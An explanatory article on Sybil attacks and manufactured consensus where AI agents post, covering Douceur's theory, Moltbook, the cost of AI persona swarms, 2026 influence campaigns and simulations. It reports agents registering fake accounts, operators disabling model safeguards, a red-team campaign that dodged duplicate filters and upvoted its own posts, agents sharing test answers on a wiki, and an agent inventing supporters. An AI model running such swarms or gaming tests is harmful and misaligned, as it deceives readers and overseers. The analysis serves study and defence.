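# Sybil attacks and manufactured consensus in forums populated by language model agents

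## What is a Sybil attack when the participants are AI agents?

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to gain influence meant for many separate parties. Familiar targets are polls, product ratings, discussion forums and networks of computers that check one another's work. Some forums now have AI agents as members. These are large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that run with tools and instructions and can read, post and vote without a person approving each step. An operator is the person or organisation that controls one or more accounts or agents. An operator who runs fifty agents on such a forum, each posting as though it had no connection to the others, is carrying out a Sybil attack. A single agent can also carry out the attack by registering many accounts, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and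 colleagues, 2026), a guide written for the Australian government, defines it in those terms.

A Sybil attacker on a forum usually wants to manufacture consensus, which means producing apparent agreement among independent participants when one operator is behind it. This works because agreement is normally informative, and twenty accounts with one author look like a crowd even though they provide only one person's information. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, note that a crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's only if its members judge independently, and that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence.

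The usual tool is the sockpuppet, an account whose operator deceptively controls at least one other account in the same community. Some researchers don't require deception. Kumar, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, counted any account whose owner had a second one, and found 3,656 of them in nine comment communities with 2.9 million users. Some were "pretenders" that passed as separate people, while others were openly linked. In 30% of pairs, one account supported the other in discussion, and in 10% it attacked the other. The supporting accounts tended to be pretenders, unlike the attacking ones, which Kumar and colleagues took to mean that disguise matters mainly when the aim is to fake public agreement.

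### Why strangers cannot prove that they are separate

*The Sybil Attack*, a short 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, introduced the name, which comes from a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The paper deals with peer-to-peer networks, which keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that one hostile machine cannot destroy it. This protection fails if a single machine is posing as all of those computers under different names.

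Douceur distinguished entities, the real participants, from identities, the names under which they appear. In his model, every message travels through a shared communication cloud, so nobody can trace it to the machine that sent it. The model otherwise favours the defence, because all messages arrive and nobody can jam the network. To check whether two identities belong to different entities, a participant can ask a trusted authority, run a test, or rely on what others report.

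Two unknown identities can show that they belong to different participants only by doing something that one participant could not do alone, so a tester has to demand resources. The tester might accept only replies that arrive within a short interval, require each identity to store a large block of random data, or set a puzzle. In Douceur's puzzle, the tester picks a random number, and the identity must find numbers to put before and after it so that a hash function (a standard scrambling routine) turns the whole string into one that ends in a given number of zeros. The only way to solve the puzzle is to try candidates, and each extra zero doubles the work, but checking an answer takes one step.

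Suppose a forum has 200 honest members, each with the minimum resources needed to pass the test, and one attacker with 50 times as much. The weakest honest member must be able to pass, so the attacker can pass 50 times and appear as 50 members, a fifth of the apparent total of 250. In general, an attacker with r times the minimum resources can pass as about r identities, and this is a favourable case for the defence.

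A resource test limits the number of false identities only if the tester examines everyone at the same moment. If the forum tests newcomers as they arrive, an attacker can solve 50 puzzles on Monday and use the same machines to solve 50 more on Tuesday. After twenty days, 1,000 of the forum's 1,200 members are false, and the number has no fixed limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking each identity for new excerpts of its stored data and remove any identity that has deleted it. But honest members must then give up most of their disk space to the test for as long as they belong to the forum.

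Having members vouch for newcomers does not protect the forum. Suppose it admits anyone for whom ten accepted members vouch. The attacker can easily get ten false identities through the test, and those ten can then vouch for as many more as the attacker likes. To keep this attacker out, the forum would have to require more than 50 members to vouch for each newcomer, including honest ones.

Vouching also fails when members run their tests at different times, even if the attacker has no surplus. The attacker shows a different identity to each group of ten members, so in a forum of 200 it gains 20 identities, each with ten honest vouchers. A forum that could withstand a third of its identities being false could then withstand only one attacker in every sixty participants.

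Douceur concluded that a network without an authority is safe only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and the required vouchers outnumber the attackers. He thought no large network could meet those conditions. (The result limits how many identities an attacker can hold, and it does not follow that holding them pays. Fifty false members are a fifth of a small forum and a rounding error in a forum of a million.)

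"Authority" has a broad meaning here. A network that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies, often implicitly, on whoever allocates the addresses. Douceur warned that an unrelated change to the address system could remove this protection. Later work has relied heavily on authorities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers, about half of which either recommended certification or stated the problem without solving it.

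### How an agent reads and posts

A language model only takes in text, held in its context window, and produces more text. Software around the model turns that output into actions and feeds the results back in. On Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, a timer starts this cycle. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, and the agent then fetches a list of instructions from the forum's server and follows them step by step.

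Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, put thirteen agents on the site for a week and published the list of steps used for each visit. The agent answers comments on its own posts, fetches the 25 newest posts, picks three and comments on them. It upvotes what it finds interesting, follows accounts it has upvoted several times, and writes a post if it has something to say. Then it saves the time of the visit. The agent does all of this through an API, an interface for programs, so a vote is one short request that looks the same whether it comes from someone's only agent or from one of forty copies.

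Very little of the model's input on such a visit comes from the forum. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, examined the input of one representative agent and found about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of fixed material, such as system instructions, tool descriptions, and files that give the agent its character. A typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8% of the total. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists votes, pinned posts and "hot" rankings among the social signals that reach an agent along with the posts. Unless the agent looks elsewhere, it has only a name, some text and a few such signals to judge who is speaking.

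The agent may also have little memory to rely on. Dube and colleagues found that agents lose the posts they read after a visit unless they write a note about them, so an agent can fail to recognize the same dozen accounts it saw agreeing with one another yesterday. Set-ups vary, though. The agents in Wilson and colleagues' study kept a running session, and the software condensed older material into a summary when the session filled up.

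Before making a comment or post visible, Moltbook may require the agent to solve a maths word problem hidden in scrambled text, within five minutes. This test cannot limit the number of accounts, because one model can solve the problems for several accounts in turn. Douceur showed that when identities are tested one at a time, there is no limit to how many a single participant can present.

Moltbook relies on an outside authority, X, to limit how many agents one person can register. A new agent registers with a single request, and a human then confirms it by email and with a post on X. Moltbook's rule of one agent per human therefore depends on how hard it is to get another X account. Wilson and colleagues mention online reports of agents creating other agents that can pass even this check.

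### Accounts, operators and base models

Douceur distinguished identities from the entities behind them. In a forum of AI agents, the identities are the accounts the forum displays, and the entities are the operators, the people or organisations that control those accounts. Language models add a third element, the base model that an agent runs on, such as GPT 5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Any number of agents can share one base model.

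The numbers of operators, accounts and base models can differ a good deal. Wilson and colleagues, a single operator, ran thirteen accounts on five base models, with nine agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash and one on each of four other models. Two of the Gemini agents differed only in the file that described their personality, yet one averaged 9 words per contribution and the other 261. A reader who sorted accounts by style would be unlikely to group those two together.

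A hypothetical thread shows why it matters whether one counts accounts, operators or base models. Someone asks whether the new version of a backup program can still open old archives. A hundred accounts answer. Five operators control them, and the agents behind them run on two base models, P and Q.

| Operator | Accounts | Base model | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | P | yes |
| B | 5 | P | no |
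| C | 5 | P | no |
| D | 5 | Q | no |
| E | 5 | Q | yes |

"Yes" wins 85 to 15 if we count accounts, but "no" wins 3 to 2 if we count operators. Operator A sells the program and told all eighty of its agents to say "yes", so their replies reflect A's interest and not anything model P worked out. Counting base models doesn't produce a winner, since each appears on both sides, but the base models do affect how much weight to give agreement among the other operators. B and C both run on P, so if P learned from an outdated manual, both will be wrong. D's agreement with B counts for more because D runs on Q, but only if Q learned from a different source.

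Suppose that companies B, C, D and E each run five agents for five departments and label every agent with the company's name. Nobody would call these agents sockpuppets. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy also allows editors to have legitimate alternative accounts, but forbids using them "to mislead, deceive, disrupt, or undermine consensus", which includes giving an impression of more support than exists. Under the policy, accounts without a public link between them should stay off each other's topics altogether, and innocent intentions are usually no excuse.

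It is ordinary engineering for one operator to run several agent accounts. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, distinguish agents that act for independent principals (the people or organisations they serve) from swarms that divide up work for a single principal. Such a swarm becomes a Sybil attack when it enters a setting that counts participants and passes for several parties. Schroeder and colleagues draw a similar line for personal AI tools that help people take part in civic life, which they say could do good if users disclose them and nobody impersonates anyone. Disclosure removes the deception but doesn't change the count, so company B in the thread above would still have five votes.

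### Are honest copies of one model Sybils?

Now suppose there is no operator A, and each of the hundred accounts has its own honest operator. Ninety of these operators happened to choose model P. Their agents all wrongly answer "yes" because of the outdated manual.

Under the ordinary definition, nothing like a Sybil attack has taken place, because no party has presented itself as several. Reid and colleagues treat each running copy of an agent, with its own context, as a distinct entity. The copies may well differ in relevant ways. One operator may have given an agent the program's source code, and another may have had an agent try the upgrade, so each of those agents has its own information to report. Their operators also have separate interests, which a vote is supposed to register. Shared mistakes are not normally a reason to deny someone a vote, since people who trained at the same school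 share mistakes too.

The opposing argument is that people who read the thread are misled just as badly as they are by operator A. Reid and colleagues call the result "false consensus" and describe two ways it can arise. Agents can persuade one another, or they can share an error from the start because they share a model, even if they have never read each other's posts.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, extends the term to "epistemic Sybils", which are reports that add no information about the question given the earlier reports. Formally, I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where Θ is the truth, R the reports so far and Z the new one. The definition doesn't depend on identity or intent, so a report can meet it even when an agent is honestly passing on what it has read. Suppose two agents, each right 70% of the time, both answer yes to a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely beforehand.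 The probability that they are right is 70% if the second copied the first and about 84.5% if they judged independently, but their posts look the same in both cases.

Bara also measured the effect by having a small language model read short memos about the revenue of invented companies and work out a total from three figures. Bara pooled the estimates as if they were independent and checked how often the resulting 95% interval contained the true value. It did so 94% of the time with one estimate, 40% with 16 estimates from the same memo, and 26% with 32 from the same memo, because adding estimates narrowed the interval without making the pooled figure more accurate. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the interval contained the true value 93% of the time.

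Much of that failure comes from the shared memo, which would have misled sixteen different models as well. But the model's own reading errors were also correlated, at 0.719, where 1 would mean identical errors. That figure comes from one small model on one artificial task, so it is weak evidence about other models or tasks.

Bara's mathematical model also partly supports the case for honest copies. Repeated readings of one source help because they average out some of the reading errors, but only up to a ceiling, and a shared base model lowers that ceiling. Ninety copies therefore count for more than one voice but far less than ninety.

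It seems best to keep "Sybil attack" for the deceptive case, because the remedies differ. A forum can ban operator A's eighty accounts, but banning ninety honest agents for running on a popular model would punish people who did nothing wrong and discard whatever their agents had found out for themselves. For a question of fact, it makes sense to give the ninety agents' matching answers less weight than ninety independent ones.

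To do that, a forum has to know which accounts share a model, and at present it mostly cannot. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the files that configure a Moltbook agent stay on its operator's machine, where the forum cannot access them. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) found that in the forum's public records, the software framework field was empty for all 171,700 accounts, and 8 of the 230 profile texts examined named a base model.

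## How is a crowd of AI personas made, and what does it cost?

An operator who wants a thousand accounts to agree has to give each one a persona, which is a name, history, style and set of opinions that let it pass as a distinct participant. Schroeder and colleagues call a set of personas run by AI agents a "swarm" if the agents keep lasting identities and memories and work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents must also adapt to the responses they get, need little human oversight, and be able to operate on several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts followed rigid scripts, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike.

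### From account to crowd

The operator first needs accounts. Most large platforms text each new user a code, so every account needs a working phone number. Someone running fake accounts by hand had to get SIM cards and type in the codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an open market that has replaced this work, in which "SIM farms" sell verifications for fake profiles. Other sellers offer finished accounts, and DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that this trade keeps expanding.

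AI agents can also register the fake accounts. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported that hundreds of agents had opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves. The investigation linked one campaign to IntelEye, an Israeli company. According to The Jerusalem Post, IntelEye's co-founder said that the company instead bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, and that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked.

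Staff running fake accounts once had to invent each persona and keep track of who was posing as whom. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. A model can write a biography for such a persona in seconds, and Wilson and colleagues showed with their agents that changing one personality file is enough to make two personas sound different.

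A new account that argues about an election looks suspicious, so operators first give each account a posting history. Doing this by hand takes weeks of small talk per account. A model can write the small talk for a thousand accounts at once, but the accounts still take weeks to age, so the operator has to wait or buy old ones. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to be well suited to long operations, because agents can stay in a community around the clock and shift its conversation gradually.

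People used to write each message themselves or paste the same one many times. Now a model can read the thread and write a reply that fits it. Models also do clerical work. The operators in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and used it to extract usernames and format data for worksheets.

The accounts then have to support one another by liking, re-sharing and answering each other's posts, which makes a view look popular and can lead a recommendation algorithm to show it to more people. In older operations, people scheduled this activity, read the responses, worked out what had succeeded and reported to a superior. The operators in the June report had ChatGPT draft and polish their work reports. Schroeder and colleagues predict that swarms will eventually run millions of small tests and spread whichever versions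 get the best response, with no analyst involved.

### Agents that know their teammates

Mutual support may not need a schedule either. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of fifty agents. Ten were told to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other forty played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the candidate's side and half against it.

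In one version of the experiment, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In a third, they held a private discussion every five rounds, where they reviewed how their posts had done and proposed tactics. A separate agent then merged the proposals into a list of five.

| | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
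| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Original posts on the network with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

An agent picking at random among the other 49 would choose a teammate about 18% of the time. The 82% figure therefore means that a common goal was enough to make the ten agents promote one another heavily, even when nobody had told them who their teammates were. Naming the teammates affected mutual support about as much as joint planning did. One agent justified a re-share by noting that the post had "already gained engagement from several teammates".

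The effect on the forty ordinary agents was smaller. They re-shared campaign posts somewhat more often but didn't comment on them more, and the campaign didn't reach a more varied audience. Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The ten agents also wrote similar posts. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, their posts scored about 0.9 for similarity to one another, compared with about 0.62 for the ordinary agents' posts. A swarm as Schroeder and colleagues define it would vary its content more. But these agents' task was to spread a message, and the simulation had no moderators looking for them.

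### The price of a thousand personas

Phone verification has a published market price. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in the journal *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a text-message verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives the averages: $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The two messaging apps can show a user's number to other people, so an operator probably has to pay for a number from the right country. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the paper's authors, called the costs "absolutely trivial", as The Jerusalem Post reported. (The phone check behind Moltbook's one-agent rule therefore costs about ten cents to pass.)

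Suppose an operator wants 1,000 personas on X, each posting once a day for 30 days, or 30,000 posts in total. The estimate below assumes that a model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written, and that one person, paid $10 an hour, supervises the personas for two hours a day.

In the cheap case, every account works, and each post takes one model call, which reads 3,000 tokens and writes 200. In the expensive case, only one account in ten works, as IntelEye reported, and each persona is a full agent that calls the model ten times per visit. Each call reads the 25,300 tokens of fixed material that Dube and colleagues found in one agent's input, and writes 200. For comparison, the last column assumes that people write all the posts, at five minutes each.

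| Item | Cheap case | Expensive case | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification | $100 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Model use | $120 | $7,890 | none |
| Labour | $600 | $600 | $25,000 |
| Total | $820 | $9,490 | $25,100 |

The supervisor's wages are the largest cost in the cheap case, and model use is the largest in the expensive one. Most of the model cost comes from reading the same fixed text 300,000 times, which a careful operator would avoid. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the expensive case would fall to about $2,400, and verification would become its largest cost. On WhatsApp or Telegram, verification would be the largest cost in both cases even at the original token price.

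The estimate leaves out several expenses, such as internet connections that make the accounts seem to be in different places and replacements for banned accounts, as well as the time accounts need to age. It also prices each account at the cost of its phone check, though a finished account may well sell for more. Even so, using AI removes the need for 2,500 hours of human writing, which would have taken about sixteen full-time workers. A company, a campaign group or one determined person could afford either of the AI versions.

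### The campaigns of 2026

US officials and security researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that several groups had already run campaigns of this kind, with agents they built on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. The officials called these campaigns among the first in which agents running on such models had handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse. No company can shut down a model that runs on an operator's own hardware. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to those countries' governments, and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

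The Iranian campaign ran in the first half of 2026 and targeted Americans. Its accounts posed as residents of major US cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and opposition to the Republican Party. The accounts had nearly 80,000 followers, but it is unclear how many people read the posts or how many of the followers were also fake.

IntelEye's agents left comments both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu on posts about Israel's coming election. A US official said the agents had created thousands of accounts. The company told the Times that it was doing defensive research with accounts it had bought, and that the agents had not been very successful at increasing engagement. A company accused of manipulation has reason to play down its results, but comments on both sides fit a test better than an attempt to fake agreement with one side.

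Much of the evidence for these campaigns comes from anonymous officials, who described the campaigns as crude. Meta offered some support in August, when it reported a "technically significant development" in how bad actors were experimenting with AI and identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns without giving details.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns that worked through seemingly independent organisations or journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes both. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America through an invented person. They hired local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and who wrote much of the centre's published material themselves. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents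 and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used them to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. They also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These comments were the part of the operation most like a swarm, and they drew few likes, views or replies. The articles did better because real editors published them for audiences that already existed. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

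OpenAI grades operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far an operation's material spreads beyond its own accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had disrupted in Category 5. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI put two campaigns from its June report in Categories 1 and 2. These campaigns used fake American personas to join a real argument about data centres, with little sign of attention from outside their own networks. The grades cover only operators who used ChatGPT, so OpenAI could miss campaigns that ran on downloaded models, like the ones in the Times investigation.

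Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* gives reason to doubt that such campaigns are typical. The contractor tracked inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X and found that their posting fell by half between 2024 and 2026, while the number of accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. It concluded that the operators were probably using AI to improve their content and probably not to create accounts. But such a count can include only accounts that somebody has recognized as fake, so it would miss a convincing swarm.

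Fake activity is already common on social media. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026), a joint investigation by European public broadcasters, examined at least 17.5 million comments on the broadcasters' Instagram and Facebook accounts from April 2025 to March 2026 and found bot-driven hate speech, political campaigns and commercial spam. Discussion of Iran attracted more coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning activity by accounts that act together and hide their connection, than any other topic.

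### Does faked agreement change minds?

Schroeder and colleagues think the main danger of swarms is faked agreement, more than false content. A swarm can post the same view in many separate communities, adapt it to each one's language, and add likes. Someone who sees the view in several unrelated places will take it for a majority opinion, perhaps one shared across party lines. Some people then adopt the view and spread it themselves.

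A crowd of AI personas can mislead readers without making a false statement. A thousand personas could each post a fact about a new tax and add that they oppose it. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but readers would overestimate how many people oppose the tax. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to look for secretly connected accounts, whether or not their posts are true.

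They say these harms depend largely on whether a platform rewards coordinated posting, and that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying on outlets they trust.

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) distinguishes AI's effect on how propaganda is produced from the propaganda's effect on its audience. The changes in production are easy to document. Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles. DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

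The best-known field evidence supports this caution. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake accounts on Twitter during the US election. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found 1% of users saw 70% of the material and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They respond that the operation could post, learn and adjust only as fast as its human staff, and that AI removes those limits. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and votes could miss. Some operators may welcome exposure, since news of fake accounts makes people doubt the real ones.

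The first of these answers is plausible, but the 2026 campaigns so far don't support it. The published figures count followers, likes and articles placed, which measure reach, and the mass comments in OpenAI's Iranian case had little reach. Schroeder and colleagues note that language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings, but participants there have agreed to read what the model writes. A direct test of their theory would measure whether people who have encountered a swarm misjudge how many others hold the view it promotes, which follower counts and turnout figures can't show.

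Simulations can show how a crowd's influence might depend on its size. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models the profiles of 200 Reddit users and had them discuss four topics for fifty rounds. They then repeated the discussions with 80 added agents that always argued against the side most users had started on. The share of simulated users who ended up against capitalism rose from 2% to 35.2%. Opposition to abortion rose from 7.5% to 20%, and support for Brexit from 8% to 29.5%. Opposition to feminism rose only from zero to 0.5%.

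On the topic of abortion, He and colleagues also varied the number of agents. Five or twenty agents had no detectable effect on the 200 users, and opinion first shifted with forty. If that ratio of one agent to five users held elsewhere, 1,000 personas could sway a forum of 5,000 members but would be far too few for a platform the size of X. But in a smaller group of 50 simulated users, one agent whose posts reached everybody raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9%. An operator who can get a few posts to the top of a feed may therefore need far fewer accounts, and likes from the other personas are one way to get them there.

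The lasting effect also depended on when the agents left. When He and colleagues withdrew the 80 agents after ten rounds, opposition ended only one point above its normal level, but when they withdrew them at round thirty, it stayed 5.5 points above. By then the simulated users were repeating the view to one another.

The users in this experiment were language models playing people, and they didn't always adopt even the starting opinions in their profiles. How far real people would change their opinions is unknown. The experiment is better evidence about forums where the readers are also AI agents.

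## What has happened on sites where AI agents post?

Three cases from 2026 show what agents have done on real sites, where it is much harder than in a simulation to tell who is behind an account. One involves Moltbook, another a small German wiki that agents filled with messages to one another, and the third a British government test in which an agent invented supporters for itself.

### How many participants did Moltbook have?

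Within days of opening in January 2026, Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents. On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to the site's database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. A configuration mistake had left the database open to anyone. *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz's report, says the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site didn't limit how fast someone could register agents, so a short program could have added millions more. It also had no way to check that a poster was an AI, and a person could post as an "agent" with a single request.

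The ratio of 88 to 1 is an average, so a typical owner wasn't necessarily running 88 agents. Most of the registered agents may never have done anything. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collected the site's public posts and comments up to 5 February and found 22,020 accounts that had written something, less than 2% of the advertised total. Li also found 18,651 X accounts listed as owners, which suggests that most of the active agents didn't share an owner with another active agent.

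But an owner in these records is an X account, and one person can hold many X accounts. About 31% of the owner accounts had no followers, as one would expect of accounts opened only to register an agent. Li also found 6,823 agents whose names differed from at least two others only by a number or a common ending such as "bot", including 167 called "coalition_node". Some of these matches must be coincidences (125 agents were variations on "Gpt"), but many look like batches from one operator. The number of operators behind the active accounts is unknown and could be well below 18,651.

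Wiz's researchers confirmed that the open database also let them rewrite other people's posts, and they warned that votes and scores from the forum's early period might be unreliable too. Moltbook closed the security gaps within hours of the first report.

### Why the comment counts misled people

Moltbook's most prominent posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments each. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, by the security research team Zenity Labs, attributes these counts to the same agents commenting repeatedly, rather than to a society of tens of thousands of agents. The forum's "Hot" list had stopped rotating, and some posts had stayed near the top for more than 17 days, so agents fetched the same list on each visit and commented on the same posts again.

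An agent that visits every 30 minutes makes 816 visits in 17 days. If each agent commented on the top post at every visit, about 140 agents could produce 113,000 comments. Few agents can have commented that often, but the total is still a poor measure of how many took part. Repeated votes did not add up in the same way, because a second upvote from the same agent cancelled its first. An agent that upvoted the post on all 816 visits would have added nothing to its score. This is why some posts had a huge number of comments and comparatively few votes.

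Li found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, or 32% of all the comments on the site, and had posted almost all of them on a single day. On 877 posts, at least two of the four had commented, typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person controlled all four. Two unconnected programs that both responded immediately to new posts might also comment within seconds of each other, but these accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a post, so a shared script is the likelier explanation. The timing shows common control, but not whether the four accounts were pretending to agree about anything.

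### Zenity's campaign

Zenity Labs also ran its own campaign on Moltbook to find out how many agents were active and whether posts alone could get them to act. The team chose a harmless action, opening a web page. Each post linked to a page that Zenity controlled, and the page's server recorded the internet address of whatever fetched it.

The team first wrote a post by hand, which got five upvotes, several comments and a few visits to the page. When the team posted the same text again, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours. A reworded version got no votes or comments. Cryptocurrency spam was pushing new posts out of view within minutes. The team estimated that a post needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to enter the top ten of the "Hot" list.

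The team then moved its trials off the site. It saved copies of the forum's list of new posts, replaced one post with a draft of its own, and gave the list to test agents running on GPT-5.2 and two Claude models. The agents largely ignored simple attempts to insert instructions, and they skipped or downvoted posts that begged for engagement. They responded better to stories, open questions and discussions of how agents are configured.

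For the real campaign, Zenity's team opened several accounts and controlled them from one place. Automated jobs wrote a new post each time, varying the persona and tone to avoid the duplicate filter, and had the accounts upvote one another's posts. One post received 19 comments from other agents and 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity's own accounts. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. Some agents began publishing their own variations of the posts.

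This was a Sybil attack on a live forum of agents, and it got agents to act. The evidence that the fake votes helped is much weaker, because Zenity didn't compare posts that had coordinated votes with posts that had none. Agents also fetch the newest posts first by default, so 14 extra votes would not have moved a post up the list they saw. The votes may have made a post look more credible to an agent that had already found it, as the team intended, but the well-tested wording and the large number of posts could explain the result without them.

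The number of agents is uncertain as well. Several agents can share one internet address, and one agent's address can change from day to day. Zenity's summary gives the number as over 1,000 in one place and "hundreds" in another. Fetching a link is also a small request, and doing it doesn't mean the agent has adopted anyone's opinion.

### Did people write the viral posts?

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism and declare humanity obsolete. Zenity Labs pointed out that an operator can tell an agent to publish a given text word for word. Li looked for signs that operators had done this.

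Li's method relies on the timer that wakes an agent at regular intervals. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can tell it to post at any moment. Li measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. An account with the same average gap but two posts minutes apart and then a long silence can easily score above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

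Only 7,807 accounts had posted often enough to get a score. About 27% of them looked autonomous and 37% looked human-prompted, with the rest in between. Li then found the first account to post on each of six viral themes.

| Theme | Timing of the first account to post on it |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular |
| Crustafarianism | very irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | very irregular |
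| Hostility to humans | mixed |
| "My human" (agents on their owners) | too few posts to score |
| Secret languages | too few posts to score |

Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". The table shows only that none of the six themes demonstrably began with an autonomous agent and that three began with accounts that posted irregularly. "My human" also has a simpler source, because Moltbook's own instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with.

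Irregular timing is also an unreliable sign of human involvement. The instructions Zenity Labs examined were for agents to post when they had something to share, so an agent could wake on schedule and still post at uneven intervals. Li did not know the true status of any account, so could not measure how often the method was wrong. Li did find that, as expected, irregular posters wrote more promotional material and more often had owners without followers. The second difference was small, with 28.5% of the most irregular accounts having such owners, against 18.3% of the most regular.

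Moltbook's shutdown after the security breach seemed to offer an independent check on the timing score, because all agents lost their access and needed a person to reconnect them. In the first six hours after the site returned, 88% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. Li took this as confirmation that the score detects human attention.

But the shutdown would have raised the scores. As Li describes the calculation, it uses all of an account's posts, so the outage counts as one long gap. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, eleven times in a row, and then once more after a 44-hour outage would score about 1.5, and Li's rule would classify it as human-prompted despite its regular schedule. (Li gives the outage as 44 hours, but the dates in the paper's methods are 68 hours apart.) The outage could also have raised the scores of the accounts that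 started the viral themes, if they were still posting after the site came back.

People probably directed some of the famous posts, since doing so took one instruction and could draw plenty of attention on the site. The timing evidence can't establish how many posts they directed.

### The wiki that agents used as a message board

The second site was a 25-year-old wiki for German-speaking software developers, where AI agents began writing in late May 2026. Four independent researchers made the episode public on 4 September. According to their account, as summarised in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026), thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models posted roughly 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names over about six weeks. The edit history that the researchers released is somewhat smaller, with 14,591 edits under 3,103 names. OpenAI later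 acknowledged the incident.

The agents were taking a test, which De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) describe in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. Each agent had to look up a number on a public statistics site, wait (usually between ten and ninety minutes), and then answer a variation of the same question, for five or six rounds. Many agents received the same questions but started at different times, so an agent in round four could write its questions and answers on the wiki, and an agent still in round two could use them to prepare. An agent kept no memory of the test after it ended, but its notes stayed on the wiki.

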